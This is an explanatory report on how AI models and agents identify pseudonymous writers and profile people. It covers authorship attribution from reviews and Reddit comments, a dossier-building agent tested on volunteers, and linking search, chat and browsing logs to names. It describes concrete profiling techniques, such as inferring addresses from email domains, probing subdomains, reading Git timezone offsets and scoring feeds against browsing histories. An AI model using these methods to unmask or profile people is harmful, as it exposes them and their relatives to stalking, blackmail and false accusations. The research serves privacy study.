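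Fable 5.2's stated confidence helped predict whether its answers were right. Excluding private reviews, it gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Someone who accepted only those answers would correctly attribute about 22% of the texts, compared with 27% for someone who accepted every answer. Only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. The other companies' models gave much less reliable estimates. DeepSeek's average confidence was 43%, but only about 5% of its answers were correct.

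Fable 5.2's answers also varied from run to run. Desai and colleagues gave it the Reddit comments five times. Overall accuracy stayed close to 30%, but only 404 of 1,240 comments received the same name every time. Of those 404 names, 310 were correct. Keeping only the repeated names therefore filters out many wrong guesses, though the model gave the same wrong name all five times for 94 comments.

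### Could the models have seen the answers?

A model could score well on such a test if its training data contained the texts with their authors' names. This cannot explain the ICML results, because the reviews and their authorship were never public. The same is true of the other private reviews, except for 19 whose text is online without the reviewer's name.

For the public texts, Desai and colleagues collected writing that appeared after September 22, 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, so that model cannot have trained on any of it. Opus 5.5 still identified who wrote 17% of the Reddit comments. It is a little harder to rule out training on these texts for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released about ten days after the researchers finished collecting them. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but such dates generally apply only to the main phase of training, and developers may use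 newer text in later phases. Since Fable 5.2 did better on the private reviews than on stories or Reddit comments, training on the public texts is unlikely to account for much of its success.

Account information could also reveal the author to the model, as Piper's reader had found. In an early trial through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Desai and colleagues saw the model quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. They then ran nearly all the tests, including every one in the table above, through direct connections that pass no account information to the model.

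Thousands of researchers who are not known for playing guessing games were also identifiable from the ICML reviews. This rules out the suspicion that Claude names Piper because she plays them.

### Is only prolific writing at risk?

Replying to Piper in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills argued that Piper was easy to guess because she was both well known and typical of a particular style. Mills had blogged under a real name for over ten years, but Claude failed to name Mills even when given a published post that accidentally included the blog's title. Claude also failed to identify a reader from travel writing and opinions, though the reader had hundreds of pages of technical writing online.

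*Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) describes a counterexample. Opus 4.7 reliably named Stevens, a self-described "minor" internet personality, from his writing, even though it denied knowing anything about him when asked directly. A follow-up post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reports that the next version refused such requests more often and could no longer name him. One little-known writer's result with one model is weak evidence about others.

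The larger dataset supports a modified version of Mills's objection. Among fiction writers, Fable 5.2 named the authors of all 34 stories by people with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of the 71 stories by people without a profile there. On Reddit, accuracy depended on how much the user had posted in the same community during the year to May 2026:

| Posts and comments in that year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
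|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Obscure writers were hard to name, but writers didn't have to be famous to be identified. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote a third of the comments by people who post one or two a week. Its overall accuracy was nearly double that of Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months earlier.

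The 31% average would not hold for Reddit users in general. Every comment in the sample had at least 200 words, which gave the models more text than a typical comment would, and the most active users contributed more comments each. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once. Results also varied by community, with 79% of comments matched to their authors in one for C++ programmers and 13% in one for anthropology questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may collect more text from programming forums because it helps their models write code.

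### Familiarity and reasoning

AI companies do not let outsiders search their training data, so Desai and colleagues used an indirect measure of exposure. They gave a model only a name or username and had it rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the right author for none of the reviews by ICML reviewers it rated 0 and for 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. On Reddit, the ratings were better than the number of posts at predicting which accounts Opus 5.5 would name.

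A model without a candidate list can hardly produce a username it has never encountered, so some relationship between a person's online exposure and the model's success is unavoidable. Fable 5.2's success at naming ICML reviewers had a correlation of 0.31 with how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a public collection of web text, compared with 0.11 for the reviewer's citations. A busy commenter may therefore be easier to identify than a respected scientist who writes little online.

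An imitation test gives further evidence that models store something about how particular people write. Opus 5.5 was given only a username and a community, wrote two comments in that user's style, and was later asked to name the author of each. Among accounts that it rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the intended user 45% of the time (74 of 166). It never did so in 149 attempts with unfamiliar accounts that it had not identified. Nobody checked whether human readers would find the imitations convincing.

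Longer reasoning helped with people the models knew slightly. In a separate sample of 442 comments, Fable 5.2's accuracy at different effort settings was:

| Familiarity with the account | Low effort | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

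The second row covers only 19 accounts, so its figures are rough. The pattern fits other research that Desai and colleagues cite, in which reasoning helped models recall rare facts more than common ones. Their main results for Fable 5.2 used high effort, and the model would probably have named more of the Reddit users at the maximum setting.

### When the model names a friend

Piper also tried texts by friends who publish little under their own names. Claude did not identify them, but its wrong answers were surprisingly close. For one friend's messages in a private group chat, it named Piper and another member of the group, both close friends of the author. It attributed a different friend's writing to yet another friend.

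Piper concluded that people pick up habits of style from their social circle, and that these habits can reveal more than they expect. Mills thought the same cases showed that the method was crude, since Claude might just pick the best-known person who writes in a given way. A commenter on the forum version of *Claude knows who you are* gave an example that fits Mills's interpretation. He is Finnish and belongs to the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with clear thinking, and Claude kept attributing another Finnish rationalist's writing to him.

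Both explanations predict that wrong answers will tend to come from the author's circle. The large study's accuracy figures can't distinguish between the explanations, because they treat all wrong names the same. They do suggest that Claude failed because the friends were obscure. When Fable 5.2 was run five times on Reddit comments, it named the right author in all five runs for only 0.4% of comments by completely unfamiliar users, but for 93% of comments by the most familiar users.

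A guess that is close but wrong can still do harm. Someone who already suspects a small group may treat a name from that group as confirmation, and the person named may have had nothing to do with the text.

### Style, subject or expertise?

When models explained their answers, they usually cited both style and content. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a story in *The New Yorker* to Joyce Carol Oates, citing its sentence fragments, menacing dialogue without quotation marks, and subject. For a signed journal review, it cited the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, specialist interpretation of one economic puzzle, and British spelling.

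These explanations are an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer. Piper found some of Claude's reasons absurd and suspected it had made them up afterwards. Desai and colleagues had another model check the factual claims in explanations of ICML answers, and it found support for 96% of the ones it could assess. But even if a claim about a reviewer is true, the model may not have used it to identify them.

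Comparing inputs is more informative. Reviewers sometimes recommend their own papers, which is an obvious clue to their identity. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who did this and 17% of those who did not. Only 7% of the reviews contained such recommendations, so they cannot explain most of the successes.

Desai and colleagues also measured how much knowing who works on a subject helps Opus 5.5 identify an author. For each of 34 recent papers, they gave it five keywords and asked for two researchers in the area, and it named one of the authors 12% of the time. It succeeded for 53% of the papers when given the title and abstract, and for 76% when given the full text and asked to name the likely authors. Knowing who works on a subject therefore narrows the candidates a great deal for papers, but it was almost useless by itself for journal reviews, because many people could have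 reviewed any given paper. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer 2% of the time from the paper's title and abstract, compared with 28% from the review itself.

Some of the gain from reading a full text comes from its extra detail about methods, opinions and earlier research, not from its style. A closer test of style had an AI rewrite texts to change the wording but keep the meaning. Accuracy fell for nearly every kind of text, but not to zero, so both wording and content must have contributed.

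Double-blind peer review hides authors' names from reviewers as well as reviewers' names from authors. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave two older open-weight models a paper's title and abstract, along with the names of its last author and four researchers working on similar topics. The better model ranked the last author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the other four researchers could come from any field, it was right 69% of the time, so much of its success in that version came from matching topics.

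The model did about twice as well as chance, which is a safer comparison than the human score of 11% that Gloire and Mitra stress. The human score makes the model look almost four times as good, but it is well below what random guessing would have achieved. It comes from 20 graduate researchers who judged five papers each. Gloire and Mitra attribute the model's result to the way researchers frame problems and say that they excluded style. But an abstract is still the author's prose, and the experiment does not separate framing from style.

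In their test, the models identified a paper's least-published author about as well as its most-published one. Prominence seems to matter less when a model is given a list of possible authors. That limits Mills's reassurance, because an employer or a conference organizer often has such a list. The two older models needed a list, because their answers were too patchy to analyse when Gloire and Mitra let them name anyone. Opus 5.5 reached its 53% from titles and abstracts without one, although it had two guesses per paper and any co-author counted as correct.

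### A username is not a person

For reviews and papers, the right answer is normally a legal name, so one correct guess is enough to expose someone. The right answer for the Reddit comments was only a username, which Reddit displays beside the comment and the researchers had withheld from the model.

People who post without their usual name, for example from a temporary account, are at risk because a model that identifies their usual account links the post to everything else they have published there. This test did not measure how well that works across subjects, because the account had usually already been active in the community each comment came from. Someone who discusses programming under one name and an illness under another would probably be harder to link, as the bloggers with two blogs were in 2012.

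Even a correct username doesn't reveal its owner's legal identity unless the owner has disclosed it somewhere. To find the name, an attacker must then match the account's history to a person, as Lermen and colleagues did with Hacker News users, or find a record that links the account to a person. The attacker has to both identify the username and link it to a person, so the combination will expose fewer people than either step does alone.

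## What can an agent find out about a named person from open sources?

Someone who unmasks a pseudonymous account usually wants more than a name. A stalker may want an address, and a blackmailer may want something the person has kept quiet. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with a name and looks for this kind of information, and they measured how well it works and what it costs. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the study by Lermen and colleagues, whose agent spent one to four dollars looking for the name behind an account.

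### From a name to a dossier

The agent needs a person's name and enough detail to distinguish them from others with the same name. It then searches, compares what it finds, checks its guesses against further sources and writes a dossier, with almost no help from an operator. Antipov (2026) describes this process in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian news report on the study.

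The researchers limited the agent to sources that anyone can query online. These include social networks, public registers, personal websites, photographs, commercial databases and paid services that search leaked data. The agent had no access to closed government or company systems. "Open" here means that anyone can get the information, sometimes for a fee, and some of it was never meant to be public. If hackers steal a shop's customer list and it ends up in a leak search service, the customers' addresses count as open.

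About 140 volunteers agreed to let the agent investigate them. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost about $100 to produce. Of the volunteers, 89 read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire about it. They could judge its accuracy because they already knew most of the facts, such as whether an address was theirs. By contrast, nobody could confirm the names that earlier agents proposed for the scientists in Anthropic's interviews.

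The researchers have withheld the agent because of the risk of misuse, according to *AI 已经能「开盒」所有人*, a report by Zhang (2026) for the Chinese technology site ifanr.

### Sixteen dollars against 284

To compare the agent with professionals, Paleka and colleagues hired three investigators at an average of 72 dollars an hour. The investigators and the agent had to answer the same 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, covering topics such as family ties, romantic relationships and where the person lived. The investigators could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services.

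In about four hours, the investigators answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of 284 dollars per investigation. The agent reached the same score for 16 dollars. Dividing 284 by 16 gives 17.75, which is the eighteenfold saving that Paleka and colleagues report. With a larger budget, the agent overtook the investigators:

| | Average cost per person | Correct answers | Cost per correct answer |
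|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% | about $41 |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | 55% | about $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | about $7.10 |

(The last column assumes that each investigation covered one person, with an average of 12.6 questions.)

The agent's later answers cost more than its first ones. Raising its score from 55% to 78% took another 54 dollars per person and produced about three more correct answers, at nearly 19 dollars each. That is eight times the cost of the earlier answers, presumably because the remaining questions were harder, but still less than half the investigators' average cost per answer.

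The agent was cheaper than the three investigators, and it also found answers to 15 questions that none of them answered in the four hours or so they spent. The test gives only one score for the investigators, so it doesn't show what they would have achieved with more time.

The percentages are rough because the study had only seven volunteers. Each accounts for about a seventh of the questions, so one volunteer who had left unusually many or few traces online could move a score by up to 14 points. The human score also depends on which three investigators the researchers hired.

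The rules put the investigators at a disadvantage too, because they could not interview anyone, visit a place or consult some offline sources. A short talk with a neighbour might settle where somebody lives, so the investigators would probably have scored higher without these restrictions. They would also have cost more, and the target might have heard that someone was asking questions. The eighteenfold saving therefore applies only to the desk-based part of an investigation. That is the part that matters for most people, since hardly anyone would pay to send an investigator to their street.

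The 16 dollars almost certainly doesn't include the work of building the agent. An attacker would have to do that work once, or wait for someone else to release a similar tool.

### How harmless fragments add up

One volunteer's dossier contained a home address that, as far as the volunteer knew, appeared nowhere on the internet. The agent had worked it out from the family's e-mail domain, which combined an abbreviation of the street name with the house number. For example, a family at 12 Station Road might choose a domain that begins with "sr12". Most people would not recognize this as an address, but someone who knows which village the family lives in can look for a street with those initials, and there may be only one.

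In another case, the agent found signs that a volunteer's current relationship might go back to 2017. It also found that the previous one had lasted from 2017 to 2019. Neither fact would have been embarrassing alone, but together they suggested an affair. The volunteer confirmed this, saying it "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden".

Such conclusions depend heavily on the details. If the current relationship had begun in 2019, the same reasoning would have produced a false accusation. The agent wrote only that the relationship "may" go back to 2017, and a hurried reader could easily miss that word.

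Sometimes the key piece of information comes from someone else. The agent identified one volunteer as the daughter of a colonel, although neither she nor her father had ever written publicly about being related. Another dossier described how a volunteer's father had disappeared from the family home years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. A third mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution. People have little control over what relatives, friends and newspapers publish about them. The dossiers also exposed relatives and former partners who had not volunteered.

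Some of the agent's methods went beyond ordinary web searches. It tried possible names for subdomains (the first part of a web address, such as "photos" in photos.example.org) to see which ones existed. Website owners sometimes put pages there without linking to them anywhere, and assume that nobody will find them. The agent also looked at the time stamps in Git, a program that software developers use to record changes to their code. Git stores each change with the local time and its offset from universal time, so developers who publish their code may reveal the time zone they were working in.

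A time zone is a weak clue. An offset of nine hours fits Japan, but also Korea and parts of Indonesia and Siberia. The clue becomes much more useful if the person's name also appears in the programme of a conference held in Tokyo that week. A human investigator could make the same connection, but would seldom read through years of time stamps on the chance that one of them mattered. An agent can do this for a few cents, so it can check many sources that are each unlikely to help.

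Zhang reports that the agent also found an anonymous social media account that one volunteer had used for a long time. The attack in the LinkedIn test had the same task, but it chose from a list that was certain to contain the right account. The profiling agent had no such list, nor any assurance that the volunteer had a second account. One success doesn't show how often this would work, but it does mean that pseudonymous users have to think about searches that start from their name, such as an employer's background check, as well as searches that start from their posts.

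### What the volunteers thought of their dossiers

The 89 volunteers rated the accuracy of their dossiers at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Antipov reports that about 80% came across at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to find, whereas Zhang describes the same 80% as shocked by at least one finding. The median number of surprising findings was 11.

The volunteers also estimated how long a person would need to produce a comparable dossier. Their median answer was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a human could do it at all. At 72 dollars an hour, 30 hours of work would cost 2,160 dollars, about 22 times the 100 dollars the agent spent.

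This ratio is weaker evidence than the one from the test with investigators, because the volunteers were guessing. Few people know how long an investigation takes, and someone who has just read a secret about themselves may overestimate how hard it was to find. The test provides a rough check on their estimate, however, because the agent matched four hours of professional work for 16 dollars. If that rate held for larger budgets, 100 dollars would buy about 25 hours of such work, which is not far from what the volunteers estimated.

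Of the 89 volunteers, 27% (about 24) thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them. The share might be higher among people in general, since those with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer. But volunteers who found nothing troubling may have been less likely to finish a long document and a questionnaire, which would push the figure up. More volunteers thought that AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people (42%) than thought they should usually help (14%).

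### Mistakes in a convincing document

The dossiers had an accuracy rating of 8.2, even though almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in theirs. A detailed check of 20 volunteers' dossiers found that only about 3% of the statements were false, and about another 2% could have been either true or false.

The two figures are consistent because a long dossier is likely to contain at least one error even if the great majority of its statements are true. Suppose that each statement independently has a 3% chance of being false. The chance that a dossier with *n* statements contains no errors is then 0.97ⁿ, so about 97% of dossiers with 115 statements would contain at least one. A text of 12,800 words can easily contain more than 115 statements.

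Some of the agent's mistakes were funny. One family had set up a Facebook account for its cat, and the agent took the cat for the volunteer's sister. More seriously, the agent wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements, and the volunteer said such an accusation could end a career. Of the false statements that the study assessed for harm, 13% could have done serious damage.

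If that share applies to the 3% of statements that were false, about one statement in 250 was both false and seriously harmful. A dossier with 250 statements would contain one such error on average, along with six or seven less harmful errors and nearly 240 true statements. A reader who checks a dozen statements will probably find that all or almost all are correct, and may trust the rest. Antipov and Zhang both warn that people are more likely to believe an error when it appears in a long, mostly accurate report.

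The agent's most useful findings are the hardest to check. If it copies a job title from a company's website, a reader can open the page and compare. But an address deduced from an e-mail domain, or an affair deduced from two sets of dates, may not appear on any page, so the reader has to repeat the reasoning and judge whether another explanation fits as well. Unlike the volunteers, a stranger who ordered the dossier could not do this from memory.

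The agent compares sources, and false details that the researchers planted about one volunteer barely hindered it. But comparing sources doesn't help much when they agree and the agent misreads what they mean. For example, if a family's cat had a Facebook account with the family's surname, friends and photographs, all of those details would be consistent with the account belonging to a sister.

### Investigating thousands of people

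Hiring a private investigator to research 10,000 people at 284 dollars each would cost 2.84 million dollars and take nearly 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. If the results for seven volunteers held for everyone, the agent could answer questions about these people as well as the investigator for 160,000 dollars. Full dossiers on all of them would cost about a million dollars. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a large company or a government could, and it would no longer need skilled investigators who might object to the work or talk about it.

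Paleka and colleagues conclude that without legal limits, AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. Their experiment measured only what the agent could find, not how anyone would use the information. If anything, the results understate what a government could learn, because it could also use tax files, police records and other closed sources that the agent didn't have.

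American courts treat some kinds of aggregation as more intrusive than the separate observations. Under the mosaic theory, tracking a person's movements over a long period can count as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, even if anyone could have observed each movement. The affair that the agent uncovered is a mosaic in this sense, because only the combination of dates revealed it. But the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it does not stop a stalker or a private company from buying the same dossier.

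Pseudonymous users face the greatest danger when an attacker uses both kinds of agent. The first finds the name behind an account for a few dollars, and the second compiles a dossier on that person for about $100 more. Mistakes in the first step carry over into the second. If an attacker ordered dossiers on 100 people identified with the 90% precision of the Hacker News test, about ten would describe the wrong person. Those ten could be as accurate as the rest, giving the attacker a stranger's correct home address and family history. The attacker might notice the mistake by comparing the dossier with the account's posts, if the city or profession did not fit.

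## Can browsing histories, searches and location trails be linked to people too?

The agents described so far mostly worked from what people write and what others publish about them. People also leave records they never publish, such as their page visits, searches, phone locations and questions to chatbots. Companies often store these records under a random number and treat them as anonymous. Researchers had linked several kinds of these records to people before language models could help. In 2026 a few teams tested what the models add, mainly for searches and chats.

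### Why a trace can be unique

A combination of ordinary places or websites can single someone out, as ZIP codes and birth dates can. Suppose a phone spends every night in a block with 200 residents and every working day in an office with 500 employees, in a city of a million people. If homes and jobs were unrelated, an average of 0.1 residents would work in that office (200 × 500 / 1,000,000). The phone's owner is therefore probably the only resident who works there, and anyone with lists of the residents and the staff can look for the name that appears on both.

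Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that as few as four points in time and space can single out a person in a set of location records. Wen and Li cite this study and a 2015 study that did the same for credit card payments, neither of which required a language model.

Browsing histories are distinctive partly because people keep returning to the same few sites, a habit that *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (2026) describes as highly regular. In 2012 Olejnik and colleagues found that the resulting profiles differed from person to person and stayed stable over time. Researchers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, repeated that work with two weeks of data from about 52,000 users and confirmed both findings in *Replication* (Bird, Segall and Lopatka, 2020).

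However, a unique profile isn't always recognizable later. A visit to an unusual page makes this week's profile unique but is little help next week if the person never goes back. Help Net Security's *Confirmed* quotes the Mozilla figures for a pool of 1,766 users. More than 90% of profiles were unique, but the researchers could re-identify fewer than 10% of the users when profiles covered only 100 sites. With 10,000 sites, they could re-identify about 80%, although recognizing a returning browser does not reveal its owner's name.

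### Linking a trace to a person without a language model

In the best-known case, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users in 2006. AOL had replaced the account names with pseudonyms but kept each user's searches together, as d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*. Journalists identified one user as Thelma Arnold by reading her searches, several of which concerned her neighbourhood.

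Browsing histories can be matched to people with far less reading. People follow different accounts on social media and so see different links, and they are more likely to open a link that appears in their own feed. *De-anonymizing Web Browsing Data with Social Networks* (2017), by Su, Shukla, Narayanan and colleagues, describes an attack based on this. As *Protecting User Privacy* (2018) explains, the attack looks for the feed most likely to have produced a given history.

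Counting the links that a history and a feed have in common is not enough, because someone who follows thousands of accounts sees a large share of all links. A simplified calculation corrects for this. Suppose people are *r* times as likely to open a link from their own feed as any other link. If a history has *n* links, and *k* of them appear in a feed that contains a share *s* of all links, the feed's score is

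*k* × log₁₀(*r*) − *n* × log₁₀(1 + *s*(*r* − 1))

The first term rewards shared links, and the second penalizes large feeds. Here is an invented example with 30 visited links and *r* = 100:

| Feed | Share of all links in the feed | Visited links in the feed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows few accounts | 0.1% | 10 | 18.8 |
| Follows very many accounts | 10% | 15 | −1.1 |

The small feed is the better match even though it contains fewer of the visited links, because ten matches with such a small feed are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

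Princeton University's *Your 'anonymized' web browsing history may not be anonymous* reports that researchers identified more than 70% of 374 volunteers by comparing their browsing histories with hundreds of millions of public social media feeds. When a history contained 30 links that came from Twitter, they could find the right profile more than half the time. The method fails for people who don't use social media or whose feeds contain few outside links. It also identifies only a profile, which may be pseudonymous.

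### Who holds these traces

A browser can record every page its user opens. An internet provider can usually see which sites a household contacts, although encryption now hides most individual pages. *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (2009) describes NebuAd, an American company that used browsing histories from internet providers to target advertising. Its chief executive dismissed privacy concerns by saying that the company held no raw data on identifiable individuals. A similar company planned to cover 70% of British broadband users, protecting their privacy only with random identifiers.

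Advertising and analytics companies see visits across many sites because website owners embed the companies' code. Bird and colleagues found many such companies that could gather enough of a person's browsing history to use it as an identifier. When a site or app auctions an advertising slot, the exchange typically tells bidders which page or app the slot is on, along with a device or cookie identifier and sometimes a location. Data brokers buy records like these, combine them and resell them.

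Chatbot companies store long conversations, often alongside an account holder's real name. Zaman and Garimella (2026) report in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* that companies also share chat logs with researchers, retain them under court order and prepare them for advertising, and that some logs become public datasets.

Browsing histories, searches and location trails can each reveal who is behind a pseudonym. For example, if a browsing history shows repeated visits to the settings page of a forum account, anyone who identifies the history's owner also learns who uses the account.

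### Searches that a model can read

Ko and colleagues re-examined the AOL searches using an agent with web access. They considered only users with more than 200 searches and some signs of their location, and had a language model remove anyone who had searched for their own name or pasted in a CV. From the rest they chose 40 histories with repeated searches related to the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests.

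From 40 AOL search histories, the agent named ten people whose public records matched their searches. In one case, it combined a specialized profession with local institutions and venues until only one person fitted. The researchers checked the evidence by hand but couldn't confirm the answers because they had no account names. The 40 histories were unusually revealing, so the agent would probably name far fewer than a quarter of all AOL users. Still, the experiment tests the whole process of getting from a search log to a name, and the agent did work that AOL's critics had to do themselves in 2006.

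Modern search data can be much harder to link to people. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, requires Google to share anonymized search data with rival search engines. In July 2026 the European Commission specified that Google must remove account identifiers and exact times, reduce locations to a region or country, and leave out queries containing names or words that too few people have searched for. Google may keep at most three related queries together, so nobody receives a long history like those in the AOL release.

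d'Entremont and colleagues tested these measures on six months of searches from six countries. They chose 98,501 named people, including many speakers at conferences, whose programmes showed where they would be and when. Claude or ChatGPT helped collect public details about them, and Google's Gemini looked for searches that fitted. A visitor to a congress in Spain might, for instance, search for the staff login page of a university in Finland.

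The team proposed matches for 1,972 people, and Google checked them against its accounts. Only 93 were correct, or 0.094% of the people targeted. Leaving out proposals that Google could not judge, precision was 5.7%, which means about 16 wrong matches for every correct one. Human review improved precision but did not increase the share of people found:

| Who checked Gemini's proposals before submission? | People targeted | Correct matches | Precision | Share of targets found |
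|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher | 35,516 | 16 | 11.3% | 0.045% |
| Nobody | 62,985 | 77 | 5.2% | 0.122% |

The two groups contained different people, so the table does not isolate the effect of the review.

The researchers put the labour cost at €105 per correct match, which they considered too low to deter an attacker. But a real attacker could not ask Google which 93 matches were right, and would have to investigate many false ones. A rival search company, however, might have its own search logs to compare, which the team lacked.

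In *Anonymous in Name Only*, Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) started with 421,314 Spanish search records containing phrases such as "my name is" and had Gemini rank them by how rare the names were. They looked up the people in the top 100 records and identified about a dozen. Among 15 highly ranked queries about numerology, they identified five people. Some queries also revealed private matters. In one, a man gave his full name and asked whether he had anxiety.

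These people had typed their names, and the Commission's filter had missed the names or let them through. The researchers used Gemini to sort hundreds of thousands of records, at about a dollar per 10,000 queries, so that they only had to read the most promising ones. They matched names and regions with public sources but did not confirm the identifications with Google. Some could be wrong, since a person can type someone else's name after "my name is".

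Sánchez and colleagues found something close to a location trail in their Irish data. An Irish postcode can identify a single property, and some users had typed one as the starting point when asking for directions. The researchers used ordinary code to group queries by starting point, and found that someone had asked for directions from one house to seven nearby homes over three months. A family business was based at that address, and a public register named its manager. The researchers also investigated the addresses by hand, so this case does not show what a language model can do with location data.

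The two teams disagree about whether the data is anonymous. d'Entremont and colleagues consider the risk of identification insignificant because their success rate was below 0.47%, a threshold they derived from existing standards and assumptions about the contractual safeguards on the data. Sánchez and colleagues object that an average is a poor measure of the risk to people with the most unusual searches, and that even 0.1% of the population covered would be hundreds of thousands of people. Their objection is sound, but the measured rate of 0.094% can't be applied to that whole population, because the targets were people with public profiles and known travel dates. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for both studies. It had proposed stricter anonymization, which the Commission rejected, so it had an interest in evidence that the Commission's measures were too weak.

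### What chatbot conversations reveal

A search for "knee pain" reveals little about the person who typed it. A chatbot may ask how the injury happened, and the answer can add a place, a date and a sport. Zaman and Garimella studied the complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated for research. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages in the wider collection.

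They removed messages in which people stated their demographic details, then had Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model, infer these details from what was left. The accuracy figures below follow from their results for each group:

| Detail | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket, out of four | 52% | 40% |

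The model was good at guessing country, helped by clues such as Brazilians writing in Portuguese. On gender, it was only ten points better than always guessing "male". It recognized only half of the women, and often missed the others because it took technical questions as a sign of a man. It guessed the wrong age for everyone aged 45 or over. Even when all three answers are right, millions of people fit them, so this experiment is far from identifying anyone by name.

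The researchers also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants. Chats revealed more about age, education and voting preference than Google searches did, while searches revealed more about gender, religion and income. Someone who obtained both could therefore build a fuller profile than from either alone.

Some people try to keep their chats separate from their identity by using a proxy, a service that passes questions to the chatbot company without the user's name or internet address. The company still sees the text, and may have older conversations from the same person's named account. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could match the anonymous chats to the named account. They used embeddings to compare recent conversations with older ones from known users.

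The attack linked at least one conversation to the right account for 50% to 75% of about 30 users of AI coding tools. In WildChat, a large public collection of general conversations, it did so for up to 10% of several hundred or more users. In both cases, the researchers allowed it to wrongly match up to 10% of people who had no earlier account. If there were as many of these newcomers as known users, the WildChat attack could wrongly match as many newcomers as it correctly identified known users. The coding result is more worrying, but the group was small, and its members may have been easier to recognize because they kept working on the same projects.

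In this test, a match leads to an account, and the company would need its registration records to get a name. Ko and colleagues tried to go directly from chats to names. They selected 30 revealing sessions from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, masked names and email addresses, and gave all 30 to an agent with web access. The agent named one person, using clues about the person's location, research and career. The logs came from at most 12 people, so the researchers could confirm that the person named was one of them. One success in such a small group shows that the link is possible, but it isn't enough to estimate how often it would work.

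### Page visits and location trails

In no known experiment does a language model start with a list of visited pages or a location trail and find the person's name. The Google search data included the links that people clicked, but always alongside their searches. The closest test of page visits alone is Zaman and Garimella's work on YouTube viewing histories. They tried to infer six personal details, but not names, and viewing histories were the least informative of their four sources for five of the six.

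Success with forum posts doesn't show that language models can identify people from browsing histories. A post contains its author's own words and often facts about their life, while a visit shows only that someone opened a page, perhaps for a friend or out of curiosity. A model could read every page in a history, notice that a school timetable and a clinic's opening hours came from the same town, and search for a resident who fits. Nobody has measured how often it would find the right person. Su and colleagues demonstrated a workable attack in 2017 on people who click many links in a public social media feed, so a model would add most to the risk for people without such a feed.

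## How far do the test results apply to real pseudonymous users?

To score an attack, researchers have to know who owns each account. They usually know because the owner has made it public, so the people who try hardest to stay hidden are mostly missing from the tests. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their success rates too high. As substitutes for hidden users, they used accounts stripped of identifying details and single accounts split in two.

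### Stand-ins for people who hide

The researchers removed details from the Hacker News accounts if a web search for them would lead straight to the account's owner. They cut links to personal websites and the names of users' own software projects, and described the founder of a programming community without naming the community. The name of a local café could stay, because a search for it wouldn't lead to a particular customer.

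Removing these details makes an account less revealing, but its owner still wrote the remaining comments without trying to hide. People who link to their LinkedIn page have little reason to be vague about their employer or city in other comments. Someone with a secret to protect might mention neither, or lie about both. The results are therefore probably too high for careful users. They may be too low for careless ones, because a real attacker can use everything the researchers deleted. If someone has reused a distinctive username or once linked to a personal website, an ordinary search may be enough to find them.

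The split Reddit histories have a similar problem. Their owners wrote both halves under one username and had no reason to keep them apart, so they could keep discussing the same city and hobbies. Someone who abandons an account to escape a stalker might avoid those subjects. The researchers also selected people with at least three years between their first and last comments, which excludes anyone who starts a new account every few months. Because nobody can match film tastes that don't overlap, the film test included only users who had mentioned at least one film in both accounts, so recall among all users would have been lower than the reported 8.5%.

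Other choices made the task harder than a real attack might be. Removing a year of comments hid any conversation that continued from one half of a user's history to the other, and the attack used short lists of traits and did not measure writing style. Nobody has tested whether these choices outweigh the ones that made the task easier. The attack would probably succeed less often than it did in the tests against someone who deliberately separates two accounts, because it depends on traits that appear in both.

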